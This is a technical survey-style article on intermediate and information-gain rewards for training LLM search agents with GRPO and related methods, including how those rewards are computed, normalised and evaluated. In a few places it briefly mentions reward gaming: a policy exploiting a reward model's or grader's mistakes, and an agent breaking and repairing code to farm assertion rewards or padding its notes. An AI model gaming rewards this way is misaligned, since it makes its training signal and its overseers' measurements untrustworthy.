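# Reward signals that distinguish correct from incorrect trajectories during reinforcement learning

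## Why rewards are given before the final answer, and what they are asked to show

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. When a language model works as an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as searching the web before it answers, the trainer often has only one dependable score per attempt, which is whether the final answer was right. Many researchers therefore add rewards for the steps along the way. To justify such a reward, they commonly show that it is higher on attempts that succeed than on attempts that fail. This is worth checking, but because of how the training works, it supports the reward less than it seems to.

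### A search agent and its reward

In an example from Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, an agent must name the serial killer who buried 26 victims in a Chicago crawl space and was known as the "Killer Clown". The agent writes a line of reasoning and sends a query to a Wikipedia search tool, which returns the opening of an article on John Wayne Gacy. The agent reasons about it and answers "John Wayne Gacy".

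A *trajectory*, which many papers call a rollout, is the complete attempt from the question to the final answer. Each *turn* in it consists of some reasoning, an action such as the search, and the result of that action. The *policy* is the model under training, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its smallest actions are tokens. The *gold answer* is a reference answer that the trainer has but the agent does not see. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result.

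*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains search agents on an outcome reward alone. The model writes until it completes a search query. The system then runs the query, adds the results to the text, and lets the model continue until it answers or reaches its action limit. An answer that exactly matches the gold answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, so the quality of the queries does not directly affect the reward. Some methods give partial credit. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) rewards word overlap with the gold answer, so "Gacy" would receive 0.5 if the gold answer were "John Wayne Gacy".

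### The GRPO advantage

A reward of 1 means little until the trainer knows what the model usually earns on that question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the comparison by sampling a group of trajectories for the same question, 64 of them in that work. Each trajectory then receives an *advantage*, a measure of how much better than its group it did:

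advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of a trajectory more likely if the trajectory's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Every token the model wrote in the trajectory has the same advantage. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved text out of the update, since the model did not write it.

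Suppose four trajectories earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful trajectory's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, as they always do within a group.

Implementations differ slightly in how they compute the standard deviation. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a study of robot-arm policies, uses the version that divides by one less than the group size, which would change these numbers to 1.5 and −0.5. There would still be one push up and three smaller pushes down.

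With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula gives a correct trajectory an advantage of the square root of (number wrong / number right), whatever the trajectory contains. One success among sixteen attempts therefore gets about 3.87, while a success in a group that is half right gets 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to point out that a rare success gets the same strong push whether it came from hard reasoning, where the push is welcome, or from a lucky guess on a four-option question.

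If all four trajectories instead earn 0, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all four earn 1. Whenever all trajectories in a group score the same, the reward-driven update vanishes, and the model learns nothing from the computation used to generate them. This is called *advantage collapse*.

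Collapse can occur on hard questions because every attempt in a group may fail. A policy that solves a question 10% of the time will fail all four attempts about 66% of the time, and all sixteen about 19% of the time. At a 1% success rate, sixteen attempts all fail about 85% of the time. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported that 28–45% of question groups had identical rewards when training models of several sizes on mathematics. Across 245 training runs, this collapse rate early in training accounted for about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The problem does not necessarily fade as the model improves. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone interfaces, found that groups with identical rewards persisted and tended to become more common, because a policy that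 behaves consistently succeeds every time on some tasks and fails every time on others.

A common workaround is to discard the uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. But the questions that the model always fails still contribute nothing to the update, even though the model has the most to learn on them.

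### Which turn deserves the credit

Even when a group has mixed results, the trainer gets only one number per trajectory. The group that earned 1, 0, 0, 0 could have been answering the question about the Killer Clown. In the successful trajectory, the agent might have searched for films about clowns, found nothing useful, and answered from memory. In one of the failures, it might have written an excellent query, received the article on Gacy, and misread it. GRPO would give the useless query an advantage of 1.73 and the excellent one −0.58. Zeng and colleagues list good searches with bad final answers, and missing or broken searches with good final answers, as typical of search agents.

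Working out which actions deserve the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. An outcome reward gets this right on average because good queries appear more often in successful trajectories than bad ones do. Over enough samples, the increases in the probability of good queries should therefore outweigh the decreases. Search-R1 is evidence that an outcome reward can be enough. Using only the final reward, Jin and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter model by a relative average of 41% over baselines that retrieve documents without such training.

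A reward based only on the final answer is a noisy signal of which steps were good, and the noise grows with the length of the trajectory. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per trajectory. If a mistake at turn 3 made such an attempt fail, the roughly 60 sound turns after it would receive the same penalty.

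An *intermediate reward* is a reward for a turn or step before the final result. Some trainers use a *process reward model*, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. Others use an *information-gain reward*, which measures how much a turn changes a model's probabilities, usually the probability of the gold answer. In the example above, the query that retrieved the article on Gacy would probably earn a high information-gain reward even though the final answer was wrong.

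Intermediate rewards serve two purposes. They break ties, so that a group of four failed trajectories no longer has four identical scores, and they are meant to direct credit to the right turns. Breaking ties is much easier, because almost any number that varies between trajectories will do it, including a random one. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026), whose comparison run on outcome rewards collapsed completely, presents information gain chiefly as a way to keep the rewards in a group from becoming identical. A model that trains better with such a reward may be benefiting from the variation, the information about turns, or both.

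### Gap, AUROC and calibration

To show that a signal carries information about success, researchers usually start by sorting logged trajectories into correct and incorrect ones and comparing the signal between the two groups. The simplest summary is the *discriminative gap*, the mean of the signal on correct trajectories minus its mean on incorrect ones. If two correct trajectories have signals of 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Dou reports a mean total information gain of 4.06 on correct trajectories and 2.10 on incorrect ones, a gap of 1.96.

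The gap between the mean signals of correct and incorrect trajectories has no natural scale. Multiplying the signal by ten makes the gap ten times larger without adding any information. A few extreme values can also produce a gap. For example, if four correct trajectories have signals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1, and four incorrect ones all have 0.2, the gap is 0.4 in favor of the correct trajectories, even though three of them score below every incorrect one.

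*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems by using only the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If the correct trajectories score 0.6 and 0.4 and the incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the correct trajectory scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the example with the extreme value, the correct trajectory scores higher in only 4 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25, which is worse than chance even though the gap is positive.

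A score is *calibrated* if, read as a probability of success, it matches the observed success rate. If a calibrated process reward model gives 100 partial solutions a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should reach a correct answer. A score can order trajectories perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016) show in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. Halving every score, for example, turns 0.8 into 0.4 without changing the ranking. Conversely, a scorer that gives every trajectory the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

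In practice, process reward models tend to overestimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, estimated the true chance by having the language model complete each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. Process reward models often gave scores well above this estimate, especially with weaker language models and on harder problems. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise found that uncalibrated models typically overestimate. Park and colleagues point out that some of the error is inherent in the design, because the chance of success depends on which model will finish the solution, and the process reward model does not receive that as an input.

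How much calibration matters depends on how the score is used. Picking the best of several candidates requires only the right order, but an actual probability is needed to decide how many more attempts a question needs. Calibration also applies only to scores meant to be read as a chance of success. An information-gain reward of 0.3 is a change in a model's probabilities, so nobody expects 30% of the trajectories that contain it to succeed.

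### Three claims behind one comparison

A paper that reports a positive gap may make or imply any of three claims. The *discrimination claim* is that the signal is higher on successful trajectories. The *credit claim* is that the signal identifies the turns that caused the success. The *training claim* is that a model trained on the signal improves at the task.

A signal can discriminate between correct and incorrect trajectories without assigning credit to individual turns. For example, copying the outcome reward onto every turn of a trajectory gives a gap of 1 and an AUROC of 1, the best possible values, but no information about which turn mattered. Real signals can also show a gap for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. On an easy question, the model's probability of the gold answer may climb quickly whatever the agent does, and the agent will usually answer correctly. Pooling easy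 and hard questions then produces a gap, even if no search made any difference.

Zhang defines the credit of a turn as the difference in average reward between taking that turn and taking an alternative from the same state, then continuing under the same conditions. Logs may not be enough to determine even whether this difference is positive. Zhang proves this with a small construction, which can be pictured as a search agent. Some condition that the log does not record holds in half of all attempts. The agent searches only when the condition holds, skips the search otherwise, and always succeeds. In one possible world, searching would have worked every time, while skipping would have failed whenever the condition held, so searching raises the average reward by half a point. In another, skipping would have worked every time, while searching would have failed whenever the condition was absent,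 so searching lowers the average reward by half a point. Both worlds produce the same logs, so no analysis of those logs can tell them apart.

A reward that discriminates well does not guarantee better training either. Zhu and Wang trained a discriminator, a small network that tells the movements of a skilled teacher model from those of a student, and rewarded the student for resembling the teacher. In an early version, the discriminator was right about 99.8% of the time, but the student's success rate went from 26.2% before training to 25.4% after. In a later version, with a higher learning rate and a discriminator recipe that had reached only about 78% accuracy in a previous run, the student reached 68.8%. The runs differ in several settings, so they do not isolate a cause, and telling a teacher's movements from a student's is a different task from telling correct trajectories from incorrect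 ones.

Training can also improve when the added reward doesn't identify which steps were right. He et al. add made-up reward values when computing the mean and standard deviation of a collapsed group, in which the attempts are all wrong or all right. Every attempt in an all-wrong group then gets the same negative advantage, and every attempt in an all-right group gets the same positive one. The made-up values contain no information about individual steps, yet accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO. An improvement after adding an intermediate reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward went to the right turns, unless the experiment also includes a comparison that restores variation without adding information about individual steps.

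So the different kinds of evidence for these signals support different claims. A logged gap between correct and incorrect trajectories, or an AUROC, is evidence about discrimination. Swapping the retrieved documents comes closer to testing credit. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the model's confidence in the gold answer given the documents it retrieved with its confidence given documents from unrelated questions. This isolates the documents' effect on confidence, though the final answer might have been the same either way. Independent step labels are also evidence about credit, as far as the labels can be trusted. The claim that a signal improves training has to be tested by training with and without it, and a successful modest run leaves open what happens when the model is trained much harder to increase the same signal.

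## How information-gain and other intermediate rewards are computed

An information-gain reward compares two probabilities, one that reflects the results of a turn and one that does not. Methods differ in which text's probability they measure, which model they use to compute it, and what changes between the two measurements. These choices can give the same turn a large reward under one method and almost none under another.

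Suppose the agent, given the earlier Killer Clown question, first searches for films about clowns and finds little of use. It then searches for a murderer who dressed as a clown, retrieves the article on John Wayne Gacy, and answers. A model assigns the gold answer, "John Wayne Gacy", a probability of 0.10 before any search, 0.15 after the first turn and 0.60 after the second.

### Where the probabilities come from

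The trainer can compute these numbers before the agent answers. It takes the transcript up to the end of a turn, appends the gold answer, and computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer given everything before it. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. It takes little compute because the model generates no new text and gold answers are usually only a few tokens long.

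Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), by Wang and colleagues, measures the probability of the gold answer if the agent had to answer immediately. To do this, they insert a stock line of reasoning, roughly that there is now enough information, followed by the gold answer in the tags the agent uses for its own answers.

Long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Several of the methods therefore average the log-probabilities over the L tokens of the answer:

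log p = (1/L) × sum of log P(answer token | transcript, earlier answer tokens)

All logarithms here are natural. If the model gives the three tokens of a name probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.54, their product is 0.216, and the length-normalized probability is the cube root of that, 0.60. The model would write the full name 21.6% of the time, not 60%.

For the IGPO reward, Wang and colleagues track the probability of the answer text at each point in the attempt. Zhang instead describes the reward as the rise in the log-probability that the attempt will succeed. These probabilities can differ a lot. On a question that requires two facts, a search that finds the first fact may greatly improve the agent's chances of eventually succeeding while barely changing the probability of answering correctly right away.

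### Changes from one turn to the next

IGPO rewards each search turn with the rise in this probability since the previous turn. Its first version used a plain difference:

gain = p after the turn − p before the turn

In the example, the first search earns 0.05 and the second earns 0.45. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, build on this form. The version of IGPO published in 2026 takes the difference of the logarithms instead, which Wang and colleagues say is more stable numerically:

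gain = log p after the turn − log p before the turn

The two searches now receive rewards of log(0.15/0.10) = 0.41 and log(0.60/0.15) = 1.39. The second reward is about 3 times the first, instead of 9 times.

The logarithmic reward depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it differs most from a plain difference when the model initially gives the correct answer a very low probability. If that probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward is 2.30 with logarithms and only 0.009 as a plain difference. If it rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the rewards are 0.41 and 0.30. The logarithmic version can therefore give feedback on hard questions long before the model is close to answering them, but it can also give large rewards for changes between tiny probabilities that have little bearing on what the agent will eventually write.

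In both versions, the probabilities come from the policy being trained. The trainer treats the computed gain as a fixed number, so the update only makes a turn's tokens more or less likely, according to how well the turn scored. It does not directly teach the policy to assign more probability to the gold answer.

Because the policy keeps changing, an identical search can earn different rewards early and late in training. CIGPO avoids this by using a frozen reference model. Trainers using GRPO often keep such a model anyway, to penalize the policy for drifting too far from it. Dou defines the gain as:

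gain = log P_ref(answer | question, evidence read so far) − log P_ref(answer | question, evidence read before this turn)

Apart from the choice of model, this differs from IGPO in two ways. The formula conditions on the question and the evidence but not on the agent's reasoning, so, as written, an agent cannot raise its reward by writing a lucky guess into its notes. It also does not divide by the answer's length. If the example's probabilities are per-token averages for a three-token name, the gains triple, to 1.22 and 4.16. Dou reports raw gains averaging about 8 and ranging from −17 to +29, and caps them at ±50.

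A frozen model can become outdated as the policy improves, because text that would have helped the original model may no longer help the policy. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compromises between a frozen model and a constantly changing one by taking the probabilities from a periodically refreshed copy of the policy, called the teacher. Refreshing the teacher about every 200 updates gave the best results.

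TIPS also allows for several acceptable answers by adding up their probabilities:

potential = log(sum of the teacher's probabilities of all valid answers)

reward = α × (potential after the turn − potential before the turn)

Suppose that the trainer accepts both "John Wayne Gacy" and "Gacy". If the teacher gives them 0.10 and 0.05 after the first turn, and 0.40 and 0.20 after the second, the totals are 0.15 and 0.60 and the second search earns α × 1.39. A turn that merely moved probability from the full name to the surname would earn nothing. (IG-Search handles this differently, by averaging the log-probabilities of the answer variants, so a shift from one valid form to another can change its reward.)

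The constant α keeps these rewards small relative to the reward for a correct answer, which is 1. Xie and colleagues run a short pilot and choose α so that a typical turn earns about 0.2 in absolute value. If the two turns in the example were typical, α would be about 0.22, and they would earn 0.09 and 0.31. These rewards are a form of *potential-based shaping*, which adds the change in some function of the state to the reward and, under certain conditions, leaves the best policy unchanged.

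### Real documents against random ones

Each turn contains reasoning, a query and search results, and a comparison between turns does not separate their effects. If the agent correctly guesses "John Wayne Gacy" while planning its second search, the probability of the gold answer may jump before that search returns any documents. IGPO would still credit the whole turn.

*IG-Search* isolates the search results by holding the rest of the trajectory fixed. In that system, the agent writes a short summary after each search. To score a search, the trainer replaces the documents and the summary with pairs taken from other questions in the same batch, and computes:

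gain = log p(answer | real documents) − average of log p(answer | random documents)

The default is three random replacements. Suppose they give the gold answer length-normalized probabilities of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.144. The average of their logarithms is log(0.12), so the second search in the example receives a reward of log(0.60/0.12) = 1.61. This is slightly more than the 1.39 it received under IGPO, because the model assigns the gold answer a lower probability with irrelevant documents (0.12) than it did before the turn (0.15).

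The gap can be much larger in the other direction. *IG-Search* gives an example in which the agent must name the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The correct answer is Maximilian Wundt. The log-probability of this answer rises by 1.66, from −2.07 after the first search to −0.41 after the second. If the second search had returned random documents, the log-probability would have been −1.15, so the reward for the documents is only 0.74. The other 0.92 comes from the rest of the turn, in which the agent wrote that it now needed to find Wilhelm Wundt's father.

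The isolation is incomplete because the agent writes the replaced summary itself, so a poor summary of excellent documents can reduce the reward for the query that found them.

The trainer then corrects the raw gains. It sets any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, multiplies the remaining negative gains by 0.1, and compresses values beyond 3, so that a gain of 5 becomes about 4.1. Small gains are unreliable. In one case, a sensible query about the Eiffel Tower retrieved text that gave the correct completion date, 1889, but also mentioned 1887. The model already knew the answer, and the extra year made it slightly less confident than random documents did, for a gain of −0.24. The cutoff set the gain to zero for 36% of searches at training step 50 and 28% at step 200, so those searches received no step-level feedback.

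What survives goes only to the tokens of the search query:

query-token advantage = trajectory advantage + 0.3 × corrected gain / number of query tokens

The division prevents a long query from receiving more reward than a short one for the same documents. For an eight-token query with a gain of 1.61, the bonus is about 0.06 per token.

### Changes in the agent's next action

IGPO, CIGPO, TIPS and IG-Search all require a gold answer, which many tasks do not have. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a flight next week without giving the day, airport or budget. There may be no single reference text that a good clarifying question should make more probable. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a turn based on how much the reply affects what the agent does next.

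The trainer takes the action that the agent actually took next and scores it twice, once with the real feedback in the history and once with the feedback replaced by the text "No information found." The reward is the average change per token:

gain = (1/L) × sum of [log P(action token | history, feedback) − log P(action token | history, placeholder)]

Here L is the length of the next action, and each term also conditions on the action's earlier tokens. The reward goes to the turn that produced the feedback. The last turn has no next action, so it receives no reward.

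The probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60 in the running example are for the gold answer, so they are not enough to calculate this reward. Suppose that the agent's second query has a per-token probability of 0.30 given the results about clown films and 0.25 given the placeholder. The reward for the first search is then log(0.30/0.25) = 0.18. If the agent's final answer, "John Wayne Gacy", has a probability of 0.60 with the article and 0.12 without it, the reward for the second search is 1.61, the same as under IG-Search.

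But suppose the agent misreads the article and answers "Ted Bundy", with a probability of 0.50 given the article and 0.10 given the placeholder. The second search again earns 1.61. The InfoPO reward measures influence on the agent, whether good or bad, so the outcome reward is needed to distinguish them.

The values also tend to be positive. The agent chose its next action after reading the feedback, so that action is usually more probable with the feedback than without it. The useful information is in how the turns compare with each other, which makes the normalization in the next step important.

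### Combining the gain with the outcome

Information gains and outcome rewards are on different scales and can be combined in several ways. The method can determine whether training makes a good search in a failed attempt more or less likely.

Suppose four trajectories each make the two searches in the example, with the same gains, but only one answers correctly. With outcome rewards alone, GRPO gives every part of a failed trajectory an advantage of −0.58.

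The first version of IGPO pooled the gains with the outcome rewards, then normalized each reward by subtracting the pool's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each turn received the sum of its own normalized reward and all later ones. (The formula includes an optional discount on later rewards, which Wang and colleagues do not use in their experiments.) The pool here contains four gains of 0.05, four of 0.45, one outcome of 1 and three of 0, so its mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation about 0.30. A gain of 0.45 becomes 0.67 and a failed outcome becomes −0.84. The second search in a failed trajectory therefore receives 0.67 − 0.84 = −0.17, and training still makes it less likely, though by less than before.

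The published version of IGPO normalizes the gains and the outcomes separately. The two gains become −1 and +1, and a failure becomes −0.58. The second search now gets 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, so training makes it more likely even though the attempt failed. The sign changes because of the separate normalization, which would give the same figures with plain differences instead of logarithms, since there are only two distinct gains.

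Subtracting the mean can also penalize a useful search. The first search raised the probability of the gold answer, but its normalized gain is −1 because it helped less than the average turn. Chen and colleagues object to comparing different turns, so they compare each gain only with gains at the same turn number on the same question. Gains naturally differ between turns because early searches start from nothing and later ones build on what the agent has already found. A very good search can also leave little for the next one to add.

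In the example, this removes the gain from the calculation, because all four trajectories gained the same amount on their second search. Each of those searches gets only the outcome advantage. Comparing turns with the same number is closer to the definition of credit as the advantage of a turn over an alternative from the same state, but trajectories that have taken the same number of turns are not necessarily in the same state. Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of their contexts and found that it fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth.

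IG-Search normalizes only the trajectory's overall reward and adds the corrected gain afterward. If the outcome advantage is −0.58, a bonus of 0.06 per token raises the second query's advantage to −0.52. The table gives the advantages in a failed trajectory under each approach, assuming that the first search falls below IG-Search's cutoff.

| How the gain enters | First search | Second search | Final answer |
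|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (outcome reward only) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Joint normalization (first version of IGPO) | −0.84 | −0.17 | −0.84 |
| Separate normalization (Wang and colleagues) | −0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| Comparison at the same turn number (Chen and colleagues) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Bonus on query tokens (*IG-Search*) | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.58 |

The IG-Search bonus matters mainly when the outcome advantages are near zero, as in a group where every attempt fails. In a mixed group, it only softens the penalty for a good query in a failed attempt. The overall reward in IG-Search also checks whether the agent's summaries contain the gold answer, and this check can separate some failed attempts from others even without the bonus.

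Adding up later gains creates another problem, because early turns have more terms in their sums. If the normalized gains were independent, the sum of nine would have three times the standard deviation of a single gain, and the first search in a long trajectory would get much larger updates than the last. Chen and colleagues divide each sum by the square root of the number of terms. They also adjust *clipping*, the limit on how far one update can move the policy, so that turns with high gains can move it further.

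CIGPO also normalizes gains and outcomes separately, but does not pass later rewards back to earlier turns. Dou gives the gains a weight that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training, so that the model can learn the required output format before the quality of its reading has much effect on the reward. The weight has an effect only if the trainer applies it after normalization, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. Dou's formula for the combined reward multiplies the weight by the raw gain, which leaves it unclear whether the trainer does this.

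InfoPO adjusts the weight for each group of trajectories:

advantage = outcome advantage + β × gate × gain advantage

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(s / T))

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and β and T are constants that the trainer chooses. When every attempt has the same outcome, s is 0 and the gate is 0.5, its maximum. As outcomes become more varied, the gate falls and the outcome reward dominates. How far the gate falls depends heavily on T. With outcomes of 1, 0, 0 and 0, s is 0.433, which gives a gate of about 0.01 if T is 0.1, but 0.39 if T is 1. Since right-or-wrong rewards never have a standard deviation above 0.5, a T of 1 would keep the gate near its maximum for every group.

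TIPS avoids this group arithmetic by using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second network learns to predict how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction. The trainer adds each turn's gain at the end of that turn, which is why the size of α matters so much.

### What the calculations require

All five methods reuse trajectories that the agent has already generated, so the added cost is mostly in scoring text.

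| Method | Gold answer | Source of the probabilities | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Current policy | One scoring pass covers all turns |
| CIGPO (Dou) | Yes | Frozen reference model | One batch with a prompt for each turn |
| TIPS (Xie and colleagues) | Yes, in every accepted form | Lagged copy of the policy | About 12% more arithmetic and 16–18% more time |
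| *IG-Search* | Yes | Policy that generated the trajectories | Four contexts per search and 6.4% more time |
| InfoPO (Kong and colleagues) | No | Current policy | About 63% more time on average |

The percentages come from different tasks and hardware, so they are only a rough guide. InfoPO scores whole actions, including any reasoning in them, while the other methods score a short answer. IGPO saves time by attaching one copy of the gold answer per turn to the end of the trajectory and blocking each copy from attending to anything after its own turn. Wang and colleagues estimate this is about three times as fast as separate passes for a ten-turn trajectory.

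InfoPO computes its gain without a gold answer, but its outcome reward still requires some way to judge whether the task succeeded. Methods that need a gold answer to compute the gain can be used only in training or on test questions with known answers, so they cannot help a deployed agent decide whether its last search was useful.

### Trained scorers and sampled continuations

A process reward model does not need the gold answer to score each step. Its training labels may come from people who marked steps as sound or faulty, or from estimates of how often a partial solution leads to success. However, it is an additional model to train and run, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. Some trainers instead prompt a general language model to grade each turn against a written rubric. This avoids training a reward model, but the policy may still learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

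With any such score, the trainer must decide whether to reward its level or its change. Suppose a process reward model scores the example at 0.10 before the first search, 0.15 after it and 0.60 after the second. The two searches receive 0.05 and 0.45 if the trainer rewards changes, or 0.15 and 0.60 if it rewards levels. If the agent then made three pointless searches that left the score at 0.60, rewarding levels would give it 0.60 for each, while rewarding changes would give it nothing.

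A more direct way to value a turn is to sample continuations from it, as Park and colleagues did to check process reward models. If 3 of 16 continuations succeed from the end of the first turn and 10 of 16 from the end of the second, the second search raised the estimated success rate by about 0.44. This method measures eventual success rather than the probability of the gold answer, so it can reward a search that helps only later.

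The estimates are noisy, though, and require a lot of computation. When the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 18 points. Sampling 16 continuations from each of ten turns adds 160 partial trajectories for every trajectory scored.

Tree methods reduce the computation needed by making trajectories share their early turns. If four attempts share a first search and then split between two second queries, the average outcomes of the two branches indicate which query was better. GiGPO, which Chen and colleagues discuss, groups actions that different trajectories took from the same situation, after the trajectories have been sampled. This works well where situations recur exactly, such as positions in a game, and less well in free text, where two transcripts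 are rarely identical. Both approaches only redistribute the outcome reward, so they cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones if every trajectory fails.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) combines trees with information gain, using the rise in the gold answer's normalized likelihood to decide where to branch. It allocates more of its fixed trajectory-generation budget to continuing from search results that raised this likelihood. This changes which trajectories the model learns from, as well as how the trainer scores them.

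### Checks on documents, memory and task state

A simple program can sometimes check whether a turn made progress. Xie and colleagues built a rule-based reward to compare with TIPS. A search receives 0.10 if the tool call works and another 0.15 if an accepted answer appears in the returned text. In the running example, the search for clown films would receive 0.10 and the search that found the Gacy article would receive 0.25. The rule is easy to inspect, but it also gives the extra 0.15 for finding the same article again. On a yes-or-no question, almost any page would receive it too, because the text will usually contain the accepted answer.

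If the training data marks which documents or sentences support the answer, the trainer can instead check whether the agent has retrieved them. HotpotQA, a widely used set of questions that require facts from more than one article, has such labels for individual sentences, so the reward can be the share of supporting sentences that the agent has retrieved.

The same idea applies to agents that take notes while reading more text than fits in their context. A *recall-based memory reward* is the share of the needed facts that are in the notes after an update. If a question depends on four facts and the notes contain three, the recall is 0.75. An update that overwrites one of the three lowers the recall to 0.50, and the trainer can penalize that update directly instead of waiting for a wrong answer many turns later. But recall alone does not discourage an agent from copying everything into its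 notes, so the reward also needs a limit on the length of the notes or a penalty for irrelevant material.

For agents that write code or operate software, the trainer can inspect the result of each action. A booking task might require a reservation with the right passenger, date and fare. A coding task might have a set of test *assertions*, each of which checks one property of the program's behavior. ColBench, a benchmark in Kong and colleagues' experiments, gives partial credit for the outcome by scoring the final program on the fraction of hidden tests it passes. To reward each turn, the trainer can run the assertions after every turn and reward the change in the fraction that pass. If a program passes two of five assertions before an edit and four after it, the reward for the edit is 0.4.

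Rewarding the net change in passing assertions keeps an agent from building up reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing a working feature, because it loses as much from each break as it gains from the repair. The agent could exploit this cycle if the trainer rewarded new passes and ignored new failures. Net changes can still be misleading, since a necessary rewrite may break several assertions before it fixes them, and a turn spent reading documentation changes none.

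The main advantage of these checks over information gain is that they do not depend on a model's confidence. They cover only what someone has written a check for.

### Signals from the model's own confidence

Without a gold answer or another way to check correctness, the trainer can still measure the model's confidence. It could sample several answers after each turn and reward the turn if it makes the answers agree more. Exact matching would be too strict because it would count "Gacy" and "It was John Wayne Gacy" as different answers.

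*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The method computes the reward for a search from the model's probabilities over these groups and ties that reward to the correctness of the final answer.

Entropy is a common measure of agreement among such groups. It is zero when all answers mean the same thing and higher when they are spread evenly over many meanings. Suppose that ten sampled answers split into groups of 4, 3 and 3 before a search, and 9 and 1 after it. The entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.33, so a reward equal to the fall would be 0.76. The reward would be the same whatever answer the group of nine shared, even "Ted Bundy", so a reward of this kind needs some tie to correctness.

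*IG-Search* suggests a different substitute for the gold answer, the most common answer among the trajectories sampled for the question. The rest of its formula could stay the same. This would work as long as the majority was usually right. But if most trajectories answered "Ted Bundy", a query that retrieved the article on Gacy could earn a negative reward for making that wrong answer less likely.

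## What mathematical results guarantee

It follows from algebra alone that part of the reward gap between correct and incorrect trajectories comes from how the reward is defined. It also follows that if a shaping reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged, its total cannot distinguish correct from incorrect trajectories for the same question.

### Turn-by-turn gains telescope

Let Φ₀ be the log-probability of the gold answer before any search, and Φₖ its log-probability after turn k. If an agent makes n searches, the gains add up to

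(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel, so this is a telescoping sum. In the Killer Clown example, gains of 0.41 and 1.39 add up, apart from rounding, to log(0.60/0.10) = 1.79. An agent that went from 0.10 to 0.60 in one search or ten would have the same total. This holds for the raw gains in IGPO, CIGPO and TIPS, and for plain differences in probability.

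All trajectories for a question start from the same prompt, so they share the same Φ₀. Ranking them by total gain therefore ranks them by how probable the gold answer was just before the agent answered. In IGPO, the model that assigns this probability also writes the answer, so some gap in total gain between correct and incorrect trajectories is almost unavoidable.

To see how large it can be, suppose that the agent answers correctly with exactly the probability p that it assigns to the gold answer after its last search. (Length normalization and the inserted line of reasoning make this only approximately true.) For any signal, the discriminative gap equals the covariance of the signal with success, divided by P(1 − P), where P is the overall success rate. Here that gives

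gap in total gain = Cov(log p, p) / (P(1 − P))

The covariance is positive whenever p varies, because log p rises with p. If half the attempts end at p = 0.60 and half at 0.10, the success rate is 0.35 and the gap is 0.98. The gap is the same whether better queries raised p or the agent guessed the answer in its notes on half of its attempts.

A gap in IGPO's total gain therefore mainly shows that the model's confidence predicts what the model is about to write. The test is less circular when a separate, frozen reference model does the scoring, as in CIGPO, although the policy usually starts as a copy of that model.

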